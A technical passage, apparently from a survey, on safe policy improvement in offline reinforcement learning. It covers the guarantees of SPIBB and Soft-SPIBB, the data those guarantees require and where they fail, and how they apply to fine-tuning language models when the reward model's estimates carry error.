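Πb-SPIBB comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, its final policy π satisfies J(π, M*) ≥ J(π0, M*) − ζ, where

ζ = [ 4·V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ J(π, M̂) − J(π0, M̂) ].

V_max is the largest total reward, in absolute value, that any policy could earn. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor 2^|S| is the number of possible sets of next states, and it appears because the estimate has to be roughly right about the probability of landing in each set. The last bracket is the policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated MDP. If that gain is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. The paper's main text prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof in its appendix has it inside, as does *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues,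 2023).

The proof begins with the well-sampled pairs. Let ε be the square root in the formula. Standard results on how far a frequency can stray from the true probability show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all these pairs are accurate to within ε. (For rewards, the error is at most ε times the largest possible reward.)

The estimates for the other pairs may be badly wrong, but every policy that SPIBB considers gives those pairs the same probabilities as the baseline does. The proof therefore doesn't need to analyze them individually. It groups a well-sampled action, and the baseline's actions from then until the next well-sampled action, into one long action. Since the baseline collected the data, the dataset contains at least N∧ examples of how each long action turned out.

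It follows that every policy SPIBB considers has nearly the same value in M̂ as in M*. The difference is at most E = 2εV_max / (1 − γ), where the division by 1 − γ allows for errors that build up over many steps. Then

J(π, M*) ≥ J(π, M̂) − E ≥ J(π0, M̂) − E ≥ J(π0, M*) − 2E.

The middle step holds because SPIBB's candidate policies include the baseline, so the best of them can't do worse than the baseline in M̂. The full theorem is slightly stronger than this chain because it also includes the gain over the baseline in M̂.

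Laroche and colleagues build on an earlier result that requires enough samples of every state-action pair. In their SPIBB theorem, the minimum sample count, N∧, is a setting, and the policy keeps the baseline's behaviour for pairs that fall short of it. A higher N∧ makes the guarantee tighter but leaves fewer pairs where the policy can improve on the baseline.

The theorem has no counterpart for Π≤b-SPIBB, because lowering the probability of a rarely sampled action means relying on a poor estimate. The guarantee is also only relative to the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) stress in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and sets no minimum standard.

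The theorem requires so much data that in practice users treat N∧ as a setting to tune, as Wienhöft and colleagues point out. In the gridworld described next, even N∧ = 100 gives a first term larger than the range of possible rewards. The experiments therefore show how well the copying rule works without testing the theorem's margin.

### Tests on small problems

The gridworld is a 5 × 5 board with four moves. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% and to each side 10%. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, discounted by γ = 0.95 per step. The baseline scores 0.4, which corresponds to arriving after roughly 18 steps, and the best possible policy scores 0.6, which corresponds to roughly 10.

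Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times. Each time, they generated new datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy with every method, and calculated each policy's true performance. They reported the mean performance and the 1%-CVaR, which is the average over the worst 1% of runs.

Optimising M̂ without constraints beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may still contain only one or two examples, and a lucky example can make the optimiser overrate the action. Average performance sometimes fell as datasets grew.

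The two SPIBB versions avoided most of these failures. The worst 1% of Π≤b-SPIBB runs stayed above the baseline on average, and Πb-SPIBB did slightly worse. Πb-SPIBB could fall below the baseline, but only with a low threshold and 10 trajectories. With N∧ = 20, both versions were more cautious on small datasets and still came close to the optimum on large ones.

The results of two pessimistic methods show why it matters what a policy falls back on. Robust MDP chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. Its policy stayed in the middle of the board, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. Reward-adjusted MDP subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward for an action with N samples. At κ = 0.003, its average performance matched that of Π≤b-SPIBB, although its worst runs on small datasets were still poor. At 0.002 it behaved almost as if there were no penalty, and at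 0.004 it avoided the goal. Both methods favour states with plentiful data, regardless of the reward there, whereas SPIBB falls back on a policy that already reaches the goal.

Another test broke one of the theorem's assumptions by collecting the data with a random policy. SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it wasn't completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and thresholds of 10 or below. Πb-SPIBB now did slightly better than Π≤b-SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues explain this by noting that an action's rarity in random data doesn't suggest that the action is bad. A sensible baseline tends to choose better actions more often, so an action that is rare in its data is more likely to be bad, and dropping it usually helps.

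### When SPIBB was too cautious

To see how baseline quality matters, Laroche and colleagues generated random MDPs with 50 states (25 according to the appendix) and four actions. They built baselines that were between 10% and 90% of the way from a random policy to the best one.

SPIBB was too cautious with the weakest baselines. Unconstrained optimisation and reward-adjusted MDP performed better on average and were also safer, because almost any use of the data improves on a nearly random policy. SPIBB kept copying that policy wherever counts were low, and caught up only on larger datasets.

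With the strongest baselines, the methods had similar average performance. Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest average, followed by reward-adjusted MDP, Πb-SPIBB and unconstrained optimisation. The methods differed much more in their worst 1% of runs, where only the SPIBB versions were safe. Even Π≤b-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline when N∧ was very low.

These results suggest that copying the baseline is worthwhile when the baseline is hard to beat and an occasional very bad policy would do serious harm. If the baseline is poor, the same rule mostly delays improvement.

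### Neural networks and pseudo-counts

Counting works on a board with 25 squares, but a helicopter with a continuous position and velocity never returns to exactly the same state. Laroche and colleagues use a pseudo-count, which gives partial credit for similar states. Each recorded example of the action being considered adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or zero if the distance is more than 1. Examples of other actions add nothing. Three examples of the same action at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 give a pseudo-count of 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3.

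SPIBB-DQN builds this into DQN (deep Q-network), a method that trains a neural network to predict the value of each action. DQN's training target is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state, calculated as if the policy will take the action with the highest predicted value there. One overestimated action can therefore inflate the values of all the states that lead to it. SPIBB-DQN instead calculates the next state's value under the SPIBB policy. With the values 1, 2 and 5 from the earlier table, DQN would use 5, and SPIBB-DQN would use 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6.

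In the test task, the helicopter has nine possible thrusts and must land near a target without going too fast. Final rewards range from −1 to 10. The baseline was a partly trained DQN policy with some randomness added. Laroche and colleagues did 300 runs with datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 recorded steps.

Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of its runs averaged the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more. With thresholds of 8 or more, it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs. Its advantage was smaller when the helicopter's movements were less noisy, partly because the baseline then flew better and was harder to improve on.

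This is good evidence that the copying rule can work with neural networks, but the setting was favourable because the state consists of only four numbers and the distance between states has a clear physical meaning. The counting was also slow, taking about 20 minutes for 10,000 steps. The time grows with the square of the dataset's size, so a million steps would take more than four months. The safety theorem also doesn't cover pseudo-counts. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees mostly concern offline problems with states that can be listed in a table.

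*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) extended the idea to states made of images. Its method, deep-SPIBB, trains several networks to predict random targets and uses their errors and disagreement to estimate how unfamiliar a state is. It divides this state uncertainty by √μ(a | s), where μ is an estimate of the policy that collected the data, so actions that policy rarely took count as more uncertain. A softer version of the SPIBB rule then limits how much the new policy can change the probabilities of uncertain actions.

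Experiments compared deep-SPIBB with a pessimistic method that used the same uncertainty estimates as a penalty on value. Deep-SPIBB did better on nine of ten datasets from two simple games, and a version with one more adjustable setting did better on all ten. On Atari video games, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as much as a policy that only imitated the data, while the pessimistic method never matched the imitator.

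Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods behave when the uncertainty estimates are wrong. With deep-SPIBB, tightening the limit brings the policy back to the behaviour in the data, however poor the estimates are. Increasing a pessimistic penalty instead pushes the policy towards actions whose uncertainty the network underestimates.

On Atari, deep-SPIBB did only about as well as CQL, a strong method that doesn't explicitly estimate uncertainty. In one game, an uncertainty measure based only on how often the data-collecting policy took each action did better than a network trained on both states and actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues infer that uncertainty about states was either unimportant in that game or too poorly estimated to help much.

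## How much data do the guarantees need, and when do they break?

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB treats an action with 9 samples like one with none, and an action with 11 like one with 11,000. Nadjahi and colleagues' Soft-SPIBB replaces this cut-off with a budget in each state for how far the policy can move from the baseline. Changing the probability of a poorly sampled action uses more of the budget.

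### A budget instead of a threshold

In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π0(a | s)| ≤ ε.

Here e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and ε is the budget the user chooses.

In the earlier example, the first prompt has 10,000 observations and the second has 4. If these are split evenly between responses A and B, the error bound is 50 times larger on the second prompt. An ε just large enough to let the policy always answer B on the first prompt lets it raise the probability of B from 0.50 to only 0.51 on the second. If B is actually worse than A by 1 on the second prompt, the policy loses 0.01, compared with 0.38 for the KL-penalised policy and nothing for SPIBB.

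Soft-SPIBB can also raise the probability of a rarely tried action. In the earlier three-action example, the baseline probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sample counts 100, 100 and 3, and the estimated values 1, 2 and 5. With e simplified to 1/√N and ε set to 0.1, the best use of the budget moves about 0.15 of probability from action 1 to action 3, for an estimated gain of 0.59. SPIBB's estimated gain was 0.5, all from well-sampled actions. If the true value of action 3 is 0, the Soft-SPIBB policy does 0.15 worse than the baseline, while SPIBB still gains 0.5.

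SPIBB is the special case of this rule in which rare state-action pairs have infinite error and all others have an error of ε/2. The absolute changes to the action probabilities in a state never add up to more than 2, so the budget then does not limit well-sampled actions.

The algorithm has two versions. The exact one solves a small linear program in each state. The faster one repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error.

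### The gap in the proof

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. The first covers policies that are at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's estimated action values. Soft-SPIBB meets that condition if it stops after one round of improvement. If it runs until the policy stops changing, the guarantee comes from the second theorem, which assumes that after any action, the average error bound at the next step is at most κ times the current one, for some κ below 1/γ. The proof sums errors over time, and each step multiplies them by κγ, so the sum stays finite only if κγ is below 1.

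Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that for every discount factor γ, some problem violates this assumption. In their counterexample, the starting state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the data contain N visits to the starting state, each final state gets N/n visits on average. The average error bound across the final states is therefore at least √n times the bound at the starting state, so the assumption fails whenever √n is more than 1/γ.

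For any discount factor γ above 0.707, two final states are enough to break the assumption. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the start state has 100 visits, split evenly between the two final states. Leaving out a factor common to all states, the error bound is 0.10 at the start and 0.14 at each final state. The ratio is 1.41, but the assumption allows at most 1.05. If the visits happen to split 90 to 10, the average final-state bound is 2.1 times the bound at the start.

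Data thin out like this wherever paths branch, so the problem extends beyond this artificial example. Scholl and colleagues also checked randomly generated MDPs. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for every state-action pair.

The counterexample shows that the multi-step theorem can't be relied on. It doesn't show Soft-SPIBB producing a bad policy, because with only one action there is only one possible policy.

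The repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, adds a second constraint. Let Q̂(s, a) be the average total reward that followed action a in state s in the data. In every state, the new policy's average Q̂ must be at least as high as the baseline's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then loses at most

ε · G_max / (1 − γ),

where G_max is the largest total reward, in absolute value, that a single run can produce.

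The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies. If Q is the true value of taking an action once and then following the baseline, the new policy's gain is the sum of Σ_a Q(s, a) · (π(a | s) − π0(a | s)) over all the states it visits, with later visits discounted. The proof then splits Q into Q̂ and an error. The new constraint keeps the Q̂ part from being negative. The budget limits the loss from the error part to ε · G_max per visit, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). The proof doesn't need κ because it doesn't track errors from one step to the next, but it does assume that the recorded returns for each state-action pair are independent of each other.

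### Two million visits per pair

Scholl and colleagues tested how useful the guarantees are on a small problem called Wet Chicken. A boat on a 5 × 5 river gets more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall, but starts again upstream if it goes over. It can drift, paddle back at half or full strength, or move left or right. With γ = 0.95, the best policy scores 43.1 and random paddling scores 20.7. The baseline heads for the middle of the river, acts at random 20% of the time, and scores 29.5.

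Suppose the boat's owner accepts a loss of ζ = 8 with δ = 0.05. This is a generous allowance, since a score of 21.5 is barely better than random paddling. Rearranging SPIBB's theorem, and leaving out the gain in the estimated MDP because nobody knows it in advance, gives

N∧ = [ 32 · V_max² / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²) ] · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ).

With V_max = 20, the bracket is 32 × 400 / (64 × 0.0025) = 80,000. With 25 states and 5 actions, the logarithm is 25.85. SPIBB therefore needs about 2.07 million visits to a state-action pair before it can change the policy there. (The paper prints 1,832,114, which is the answer for δ = 0.95, and its rearranged formula omits the square on V_max.)

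The baseline takes each non-preferred action only 4% of the time. The boat would have to visit a state about 52 million times before one of these actions reached the threshold there. Until then, SPIBB returns the baseline, so Scholl and colleagues left it out of their test.

Increasing confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the data requirement by only 15%. Halving the accepted loss quadruples it, to 8.3 million, and a discount factor of 0.99 would multiply it by 25 even if V_max stayed the same.

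The repaired Soft-SPIBB can offer a guarantee with any amount of data because the user sets the budget directly. Here G_max is 40, so a budget of ε = 0.01 limits the loss to 0.01 × 40 / 0.05 = 8. With little data, though, that budget allows hardly any change from the baseline. Scholl and colleagues tried two error bounds. Hoeffding's depends only on the number of samples, while Maurer and Pontil's also uses their variance, so it can be tighter when returns vary little.

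The tests also included DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. The table gives the average score over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, and the score guaranteed by each method's bound.

| Steps in the data | Repaired Soft-SPIBB (Hoeffding) | Repaired Soft-SPIBB (Maurer–Pontil) | Bound for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
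|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

A million steps is an average of 8,000 per state-action pair. Even with that much data, the Hoeffding version gains only 2.6 of a possible 13.6 points in its worst runs, and its bound still allows a loss of 8. Tightening the budget to ε = 0.005 raises the bound to 25.5 but lowers the score to 30.9.

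DUIPI's bound reaches the baseline's score at 100,000 steps and is far above it at 500,000. It is the only bound in the table that indicates a real improvement, but it is weaker than a theorem because DUIPI assumes that values follow a normal distribution, ignores correlations between state-action pairs, and approximates how errors spread.

All the bounds held in every run, although the settings allowed them to fail in 1% of runs. The bounds are probably much looser than necessary.

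### Tighter bounds

Most of the logarithm in SPIBB's requirement comes from the factor 2^|S|. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this factor by treating one many-way transition as a chain of two-way ones. The first determines whether the boat lands in the first square, the second determines whether it lands in the second square if it missed the first, and so on. The chain is used only in the proof, so the SPIBB algorithm stays the same. The logarithm becomes log( 8·|S|²·|A|² / δ ), so the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than roughly in proportion to the number of states.

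For the river, this lowers N∧ from 2.07 million to 1.18 million. A second bound, which uses the exact distribution for two-way outcomes, lowers it to roughly 870,000. The reduction is larger with more states, but Wienhöft and colleagues still call the sample counts infeasible. A problem with 100 states, values between −1 and 1, and an accepted loss of 0.1 requires over 10 million samples per pair.

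Their result is still useful in practice because it shows how much lower N∧ can be for the same nominal guarantee. In the gridworld from the original SPIBB work, the lower threshold let the policy start improving with about half as much data.

Knowing something about the environment can reduce the data requirement much more. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools samples from state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. For example, the chance of slipping on a slippery board may be the same on every square, so a move on one square provides data about all of them. Pooling cut the data requirement by a factor of more than 100 in two of the paper's tests.

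They also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees, since such an action can't be optimal whatever the unknown probabilities are. This requires no data, and it had a similarly large effect in some tests.

Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one unlucky estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three of the test problems, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than they did with ordinary SPIBB. Raising N∧ reduced the problem. The losses stayed within the theorem's margin, but that margin is very wide at the sample counts Engelen and colleagues used.

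### Penalising values or restricting the policy

Scholl and colleagues sort safe policy improvement methods into two families. One lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions and then optimises as usual. It includes DUIPI, reward-adjusted MDP and R-MIN, which assigns the worst possible value to any state-action pair with too few samples. The other leaves the values unchanged and restricts which policies the algorithm may choose, as SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB do.

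The comparison of the families used 10,000 runs on each of two problems: the river, with a baseline that acted at random 10% of the time, and a set of random 50-state MDPs, with baselines that were hard to improve on. Every method was tuned for performance, regardless of its guarantee. SPIBB's threshold was 7 or 10, rather than the 2 million its guarantee needs. Soft-SPIBB's guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, so setting δ = 1 left it with no guarantee.

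The methods that penalise values had the best average results, especially on large datasets. The methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. With enough data, DUIPI overtook the policy-restricting methods in the worst runs on the random MDPs, but with these settings it did badly on the river, where it estimated the variance poorly. It also sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the data, until Scholl and colleagues added a rule against this.

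Among the algorithms that restrict the policy, the two original SPIBB versions performed worst. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best, but it has no safety proof. It counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget, so the policy can drop doubtful actions without using any of it. The repaired algorithm, which has a safety proof, performed slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB.

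These results support restricting the policy when data is scarce and a single bad policy would do serious harm, although the theorems guarantee almost nothing at these settings.

### What the theorems assume

SPIBB's guarantee is useful only if the baseline is acceptable, because a policy that copies a dangerous baseline also satisfies it. Galesloot and colleagues add a "shield" that removes dangerous actions from the baseline before SPIBB starts. The shield uses the data to put an interval around each transition probability, then calculates each action's worst-case chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target. If that chance is above a limit, such as 20%, the shield removes the action and shares its probability among the remaining ones. SPIBB then falls back on this shielded baseline.

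In a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. But the shield depends on prior knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. With three samples of an action, the margin of error covers every probability from 0 to 1. On small datasets, much of the benefit must therefore come from this prior knowledge rather than the data.

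**A known baseline.** To copy the baseline, SPIBB needs its probabilities. A hospital may have records of what its doctors did without having any formula for how they chose. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the frequencies in the data. This adds a further possible loss of

[ 2·R_max / (1 − γ) ] · √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

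where R_max is the largest reward for one step, N is the number of recorded trajectories and δ′ sets the confidence in the estimate. No setting of N∧ can reduce this term. If one could, an organisation could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and receive a guarantee of near-optimal performance.

The term is large. At δ′ = 0.05, it is about 16 for a test problem with 50 states, 4 actions, a maximum total reward of 1 and 2,000 trajectories.

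The method works much better than this suggests. Simão and colleagues ran it on the helicopter task, with 1,000 datasets of each size. The estimated baseline in this table is a neural network they trained to imitate the recorded actions.

| | Average, 3,000 steps | 1st percentile, 3,000 steps | Average, 10,000 steps | 1st percentile, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
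| Estimated baseline | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |

With 10,000 steps of data, Soft-SPIBB performed almost as well with an imitation of the baseline as with the true baseline. With 3,000 steps, the version using the imitation still beat the true baseline on average, but its bad runs did much worse than the baseline. The assumption that the baseline's probabilities are known is easy to meet when the baseline is a language model, because the developers can compute them directly.

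The theorems rely on visit counts, so they need a finite list of states that recur. Delgrange and colleagues replace the list with a learned representation and a learned model of the environment. Their loss bound depends on the model's average error in predicting rewards and next states, over the situations that the current policy reaches, and doesn't require enough samples of every state-action pair.

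In return, the new policy has to stay very close to the current one. In every state, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one must stay below 1/γ. An action with probability 0.50 can rise to at most 0.526 at γ = 0.95 and 0.505 at γ = 0.99. The setting is also online, so the algorithm collects new data after each update. The guarantee compares each policy with the one just before it, rather than with a fixed baseline.

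The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, discourages larger changes but doesn't forbid them. It outperformed PPO overall on 57 Atari games, which shows that the idea is compatible with good performance but doesn't test the bound.

The guarantees assume that users and conditions stay the same, because old records are a poor guide once either changes. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) relaxes this assumption by supposing that performance follows a smooth trend over time, which the algorithm can project forward. In its experiments, methods that ignore change could be more likely to deploy an unsafe policy when changes were slow than when they were fast.

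The guarantees assume that rewards are measured without bias. Galesloot and colleagues treat the reward function as known and say that this loses no generality. That is reasonable for steering a boat or crossing a maze, where more samples bring the average reward closer to the truth. But if annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, ten thousand comparisons will only measure that preference more precisely. SPIBB will treat the high sample count as strong evidence, and the policy will move towards longer answers. No value of the threshold N∧ prevents this. In tasks with many steps, a bias of 0.1 per step can add up to as much as 2 points at γ = 0.95.

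*LEASE* (2024) derives a policy-improvement bound for offline learning with a reward model trained on limited preference labels. The bound includes a coefficient for how much the new policy's states and actions differ from those in the data. The bound addresses error from having too few labels, but if the labels are biased, the reward model can fit them perfectly and still be wrong.

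## What does the guarantee become for a language model?

A language model that answers each prompt with one complete response makes a single choice per prompt, so its safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. The guarantee requires a limit on the error in the estimated reward for each response, but it doesn't involve a discount factor or the number of states.

### The one-step bound

Suppose that for every prompt x and response y, the estimated reward r̂(x, y) is within e(x, y) of the true reward r(x, y). On one prompt, the new policy's true gain over the baseline is the sum over responses of (π(y | x) − π0(y | x)) · r(x, y). Replacing r by r̂ changes this sum most when r̂ overrates every response that gained probability and underrates every response that lost it. Allowing for that worst case and averaging over prompts gives

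true gain ≥ estimated gain − average over x of Σ_y |π(y | x) − π0(y | x)| · e(x, y).

The sum on the right is the quantity that Soft-SPIBB limits in each state. The bound is the tightest possible given the same information, because the worst-case rewards are consistent with the error limits. It is also the one-step version of Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret. Finding the worst case for that regret is NP-hard in general, but a formula gives it in the one-step case.

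Because the changes in probability sum to zero, e only has to cover the error that remains after subtracting the best constant for each prompt.

Now suppose a developer knows only the average KL divergence from the baseline and the largest error, e_max. Pinsker's inequality says that Σ_y |π − π0| is at most √(2·KL), so

true gain ≥ estimated gain − e_max · √(2·KL).

A smaller KL doesn't fix this version. If the estimated rewards of the baseline's responses follow a normal distribution, Aouad and colleagues' limit of √(2·KL) standard deviations applies to the estimated gain. The possible gain and the possible loss then shrink at the same rate, and the bound can guarantee an improvement only if e_max is less than one standard deviation of the estimated reward. A language model can write so many different texts that the reward model's error will nearly always be larger than that for some of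 them.

### The guarantee for the two prompts

In the two-prompt example, the baseline gives responses A and B equal probability, and B's estimated reward is 1 higher than A's on both prompts. Let e be 0.02 on the prompt with 10,000 observations and 1 on the prompt with 4. Hoeffding's inequality gives about these values at 95% confidence for each prompt if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the observations are split evenly between A and B.

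| Policy | Estimated gain | Guaranteed by the KL bound | Guaranteed by the error-weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-trained at β = 0.5: B has probability 0.881 on both prompts | 0.381 | −0.43 | −0.008 |
| The same on the well-measured prompt, baseline on the other | 0.19 | −0.38 | +0.18 |
| Always B on the well-measured prompt, baseline on the other | 0.25 | −0.58 | +0.24 |

The policy with the best error-weighted guarantee has the worst KL guarantee because it moves furthest from the baseline on the prompt where moving is safe, and the KL bound counts that movement as if the error there were 1.

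Pinsker's inequality accounts for little of the difference. For the KL-trained policy, using the exact value of Σ|π − π0| but keeping e_max gives −0.38. Keeping the KL but replacing e_max with each prompt's own error gives −0.03. A KL limit that varied with the error on each prompt would therefore certify nearly as much as the error-weighted sum.

Under the error-weighted bound, moving a unit of probability from A to B adds r̂(B) − r̂(A) to the estimated gain and e(A) + e(B) to the possible loss. The move raises the guarantee only if the low end of B's range, r̂(B) − e(B), is above the high end of A's range, r̂(A) + e(A). The low end of B's range is 0.96 above the high end of A's on the well-measured prompt and 1 below it on the other prompt.

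When there are more than two responses, the policy with the largest guarantee shifts probability to the response whose error range has the highest low end. That response receives all the probability of every response whose range lies entirely below its own, and the other responses keep their baseline probabilities. This resembles SPIBB, but with overlapping error ranges in place of a minimum count. If the error limits hold, the policy does at least as well as the baseline on average for every prompt. The bound itself guarantees less, because it averages over prompts, so gains on common prompts can offset losses on rare ones.

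The error limits have to hold for all candidate responses at once. If each limit holds with 95% probability, independently of the others, and the policy chooses among 100 responses, there is a 99% chance that at least one limit fails. Optimisation will tend to pick a response whose reward exceeds its true value by more than the limit allows. When there are data on every response, a modest increase in e fixes this, because the required margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. However, there are no data on nearly all possible responses.

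### Uncertainty about the difference from the baseline

In preference learning, pessimism usually means lowering each response's score according to its own uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one such rule by imagining an adversary who can make the reward worse than the developer believes, but pays for each unit of KL divergence from that belief. If the belief is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and the adversary's price is the same β as in the KL penalty, the policy should train on

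m − s² / (2β).

Several older ways of combining an ensemble of reward models are limits or approximations of the same formula. Taking the mean score corresponds to a very large β, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a β near zero.

Hahami and colleagues also analyse the case without an adversary, where the developer follows the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty and averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. The effective reward is then m + s²/(2β). Uncertainty increases a response's effective reward because the exponential gives more weight to high values. By itself, the Bayesian justification for the KL penalty therefore supports favouring responses with uncertain rewards rather than being cautious about them.

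The subtractive rule lowers uncertain scores, but it doesn't help on the prompt with 4 observations. A and B have two observations each, so they have the same variance and their scores drop by the same amount. The subtraction cancels in the odds formula, so the policy still raises the probability of B to 0.881, no matter how large the variance is.

When the uncertainties differ, the rule can move the policy even without any estimated advantage. Suppose A and B both have an estimated reward of 1, with standard deviations of 1 for A and 0.1 for B. At β = 0.5, A's score drops to 0 and B's to 0.99, and B's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The policy moves away from A only because A's reward estimate is more uncertain, even though A may be an answer that the trusted baseline has given for years. The error-weighted bound does not count this move as an improvement, because its estimated gain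 is zero.

Absolute pessimism subtracts uncertainty from every score. The error-weighted bound is an example of pessimism relative to the baseline, which uses the low end of a response's score range if the fine-tuned model gives the response a higher probability than the baseline does, and the high end if it gives a lower one.

Safety depends on uncertainty about the difference in reward between A and B. If the reward model overrates both by the same unknown amount, each score is uncertain, but the difference is exact. Moving to B is then correct, and adding e(A) to e(B) is too cautious. If the two errors are independent, the difference is more uncertain than either score. Comparisons between responses measure the difference directly, so a preference dataset can contain strong evidence that B beats A without showing how good either is.

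Absolute pessimism also has a guarantee, which Jiang and Xie (2025) explain with a single-choice problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If a policy picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, it falls short of any other option by at most the amount by which the bound understates that option's value. If the baseline always gives the same answer, the policy therefore falls short of the baseline by at most twice the error on that answer. This is nearly as good as a baseline-relative guarantee when the data cover the baseline's answers well, as they often do if the baseline generated the dataset. On the prompt with 4 observations, the guarantee is useless because it allows a loss of 2.

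*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same principle to best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. The method picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. Its guarantee requires good data on the best choice, but not uniform coverage of all prompts and responses. It is still a form of absolute pessimism, so it does not favor what the baseline would have done.

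*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of pessimism. Its method trains a policy against a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions. The critic is trained to fit the data while making the new policy look as bad as possible relative to μ, the policy that collected the data. The new policy is trained to maximise this worst-case difference in value.

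The true values fit the data perfectly, so the critic's worst-case estimate of the gain can't exceed the true gain. If the new policy copies μ, the gain is zero whatever values the critic assigns. The best policy's worst-case gain is therefore at least zero, and so is its true gain. This holds whatever weight the critic gives to fitting the data. With no weight, the method amounts to imitating μ.

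The proof assumes unlimited data, an exact optimiser and a critic that can represent the true values. The practical version mostly kept the advantage in experiments on simulated control tasks. On one task, it beat μ with weights on the data from 0.01 to 10, whereas absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. This robustness helps offline because a developer can't try several settings on real users to find a safe one.

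In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) apply relative pessimism to language models. They fine-tune a reward model to predict human preferences while giving the responses that best-of-N sampling would choose low scores relative to a reference policy's responses. They use relative scores because preferences show only how responses compare with each other.

In a summarisation test, best-of-N sampling with the fine-tuned reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. PPO without a KL penalty also produced good summaries, although its policy ended far from the data in KL. This is evidence that a large KL need not mean a bad policy, but it isn't a guarantee for each prompt, because the comparison with the reference policy is averaged over prompts and affects only the reward model's training. When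 PPO later maximises the trained reward, nothing returns the policy to the baseline on prompts with little data.

### Known transitions

Offline reinforcement learning theory often treats the reward as known and focuses on the transitions. Jiang and Xie do this when they analyze learned models of the environment, because learning the reward is an ordinary regression problem. In text generation, the transitions are known, since adding a token to a prompt always produces the prompt plus that token. Hahami and colleagues point out that the uncertainty is therefore in the reward.

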